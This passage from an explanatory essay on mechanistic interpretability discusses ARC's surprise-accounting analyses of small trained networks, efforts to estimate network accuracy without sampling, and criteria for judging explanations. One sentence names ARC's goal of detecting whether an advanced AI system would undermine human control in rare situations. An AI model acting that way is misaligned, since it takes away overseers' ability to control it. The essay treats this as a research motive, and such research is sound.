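The 4 bits in the second row seem unnecessary, because the ratio of the coefficients in those wedges is p, q, r or s, and ARC had already compared these with 1. Without those 4 bits, the total would be 36.

Choosing what to compare the total with is harder, because ARC has no direct measurement of the optimisation that selected this network. ARC considers 40 bits plausible, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last row nearly equal. Ten 32-bit numbers take up 320 bits, so the storage limit is too high to help much.

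### Larger networks

ARC calls this analysis brute force because it goes through the regions one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for a longer sequence the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain.

The second network has four units and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC reduced the computation needed by using approximate symmetries. If a network treats two groups of inputs almost as mirror images, one calculation can cover both. ARC made two estimates this way, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was for the first. It learned enough to build by hand an improved version that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

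The third network has 16 units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked at what individual units compute. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units. If u and v are their values, they approximately follow

u_t = ReLU(u_{t-1} + v_{t-1})  
v_t = ReLU(x_t − u_{t-1} − v_{t-1})

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest input, and unit 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest input exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative.

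| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 approximately computes how far the latest input falls below the largest number so far. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the input just before the latest one, and unit 1 ignores the input before that. A maximum that leaves out one input is useful for this task because it equals the second-largest number when the input left out is the largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network that computes all ten such maxima and is right 99 percent of the time.

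For units 2 and 4, this describes what they store and how they write, keep and change it. ARC still calls its explanation of the network incomplete because it hasn't been able to turn it into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 units have denser connections, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained units to units in the handmade network. The weights are also only approximately 0, 1 or −1, and the resulting errors matter more for units that compute more complicated things.

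ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. One test takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 tests take about 29 million, which a laptop can do easily. That many tests give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers made progress in the comments on ARC's post. One approximated units 1, 6, 7 and 8 as weighted sums of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This approximation accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the four units, but the reader had only partly worked out how the network's weights produce this behavior.

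The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the network is always right when every input except the two largest is set to zero, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight. Keane also noticed that the network is linear once we know which units are active at each step, so we can multiply the steps together into a single matrix. Another commenter asked for an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the network's regularities from its weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that this was getting close. But the formula takes only two numbers as inputs, so it leaves out the other eight, which cause the errors.

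Nobody appears to have met the challenge. ARC had announced no solution by June 2026. That month, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial case of a problem that requires finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

ARC has instead concentrated on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of random feedforward networks over normally distributed inputs. For a single ReLU unit with a standard normal input, the exact average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while an estimate from 1,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.018. No such formula is available for a deep network, so Wu and colleagues follow an approximate description of the activity from layer to layer. It consists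 of averages, covariances and higher-order quantities called cumulants, which measure how far the activity departs from a normal distribution.

With 256 units per layer, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width, as long as one wants a sufficiently precise estimate. (The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.)

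Unlike these networks, the 432-parameter network is only 16 units wide, runs for ten steps, uses the same weights at every step and has been trained. Wu and colleagues list narrow, very deep and trained networks, and networks whose weights depend on one another, as open problems.

Later results don't yet change this picture. ARC launched a public contest to improve the methods for random networks, and plans to adapt them to trained ones by following each step of training. In the first phase, which used 32-layer networks, clever sampling did better than purely analytic methods, according to contestant jamesrahenry in *predicting a network without running*, though the final scores weren't yet out. The second phase uses wider and shallower networks and closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In experiments on small trained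 transformers that Hilton reported in *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the weights estimated the chance of rare outputs better than simple sampling, but not as well as more sophisticated sampling.

### Objections to the standard

A method may produce a good estimate without helping a person understand the network. For a layer of 256 units, the third-order cumulants in the basic version of Wu and colleagues' method form a table with nearly 17 million entries. Surprise accounting limits the length of an explanation, but the limit rises with the size of the network. The Sokoban network's 1.29 million parameters, at 32 bits each, take up about 41 million bits, which is more than the text of *War and Peace*. The amount of optimisation in its training may be far smaller, but ARC's definition still does not guarantee an explanation that anyone could read. Short explanations can also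 be unclear. Michaud and colleagues extracted two programs for adding the last five numbers, and only one was easy to follow.

ARC largely accepts this. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'", and it is more interested in applications such as estimating rare failures than in understanding for its own sake. But a summary of Hilton's talk presents the matching sampling principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. ARC's contest doesn't treat a low error as enough for understanding, since it also awards prizes, at ARC's discretion, to the methods that most improve understanding. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code.

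People also want explanations of things other than average accuracy. The register's 86 percent accuracy on five inputs averages over error rates of 23 percent when the first input is +1, 20 percent when it is −1 and zero when it is 0. Someone who learned only the average would miss this pattern, although the argument used to calculate the average contains it. ARC replies that it wants to be able to estimate any quantity of interest, which could include the error rate for each kind of input. Such estimates would help an auditor check a loan system for bias, because bias shows up in error rates for groups of applicants, but they wouldn't help a rejected applicant who asks about a single decision.

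The standard may also be stricter than most people need. Anyone who only wants the 432-parameter network's accuracy can estimate it by sampling, and an engineer who wants the halver to forget more slowly has to understand one weight but doesn't need to count bits. Sampling works less well for rare failures, because N random tests reveal little about a failure with a probability far below 1 in N. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error of less than 30 percent, though only in random networks. ARC eventually wants to know whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations, which tests might never reproduce. That aim could justify the strict standard if the methods ever work on trained networks.

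### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi approach the question differently. They want a way to choose between rival explanations of one network, after two research teams had published apparently valid but incompatible accounts of the same model. From four traditions in the philosophy of science they collect a list of virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, consistency and the use of general laws, but they give most weight to three others:

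- Simplicity, which one can measure by the number of things an explanation assumes, its length, or the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- Fruitfulness, or success in predicting observations that nobody used to construct the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, which means that small changes to the explanation make it worse.

For the unit that keeps 60 percent of its old value, the rule "it outputs the last nonzero input" is an explanation that is easy to vary. It is wrong for two sequences of four inputs, but one can add both as exceptions. The longer rule fits the data perfectly but still fails if a 0 comes before either sequence. The rule "its output is a vote in which recent inputs count for more" needs no exceptions.

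Another of their virtues, co-explanation, is the ability to account for several observations together. They define it as

log [ P(all observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ]

where P(· | E) is the probability of something if explanation E is true. Suppose E states only that an input of 0 leaves a network's answer unchanged. It gives no clue about the answer to a random sequence, or to the same sequence with a 0 at the end, so each yes or no has a probability of one half. But E implies that the two answers match, so the observed pair also has a probability of one half, where unrelated answers would have one quarter. The co-explanation is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A printout of the two runs treats them separately and gets no credit of this kind.

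Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four kinds of method and find that compact proofs do best. In this method, a researcher turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation allows a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. Like ARC's measures, this method penalises length or computation, but it requires a guarantee, whereas ARC accepts an estimate. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure simplicity, so weighing the virtues against one another still takes judgement.

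### Scoring the sentiment and Sokoban accounts

The table applies the criteria of ARC and of Ayonrinde and Jaburi to the accounts of the sentiment networks and the Sokoban network, which neither group has scored. For comparison, it also applies them to the record of a single run and to ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network.

| Criterion | Record of a single run | 10-parameter network | Sentiment GRU | Sokoban network |
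|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimate of performance | None | Far more efficient than sampling | None | None |
| Accuracy | Perfect for that run | Nearly perfect | High | Unknown for the account as a whole |
| Simplicity | Very low | About 40 bits | A simple mechanism, but with separate weights for each word | Not measured |
| Unification | None | Weak, because each wedge needs its own check | Strong, because a line and a few directions cover all words | Strong, because the same kernels extend and abandon plans |
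| Fruitfulness | None | A perfect handmade network | Correct predictions about removing directions from the state | Correct prediction that a longer path could win |

The accounts rank differently under the two standards. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network is the only one of the four that provides a mechanistic estimate, but it unifies less than the accounts of the two larger networks, which score well on both unification and fruitfulness.

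The sentiment account does not include a mechanistic estimate. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo showed that their simplified model nearly matched the GRU's accuracy by training the model and testing it on reviews, which is sampling. A mechanistic estimate would need data about the words people use, since nobody can deduce this from a network's weights. ARC's researcher allows for that, as long as the understanding of the network itself is mechanistic. One could measure how often words occur together in positive and negative reviews, and deduce from the GRU's line and decay rates how often the final state ends up on the wrong side. The estimate might be inaccurate, since the linear approximation of the sentiment LSTM accumulated errors over whole reviews.

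For Sokoban, the first step would be to write the program that the account still lacks. The program's results on new levels would show how accurate the description is, and its length would give a first measure of simplicity. To meet ARC's standard, someone would also have to deduce the network's success rate without running it on any levels, and researchers can't yet do the equivalent for a network with 432 parameters.
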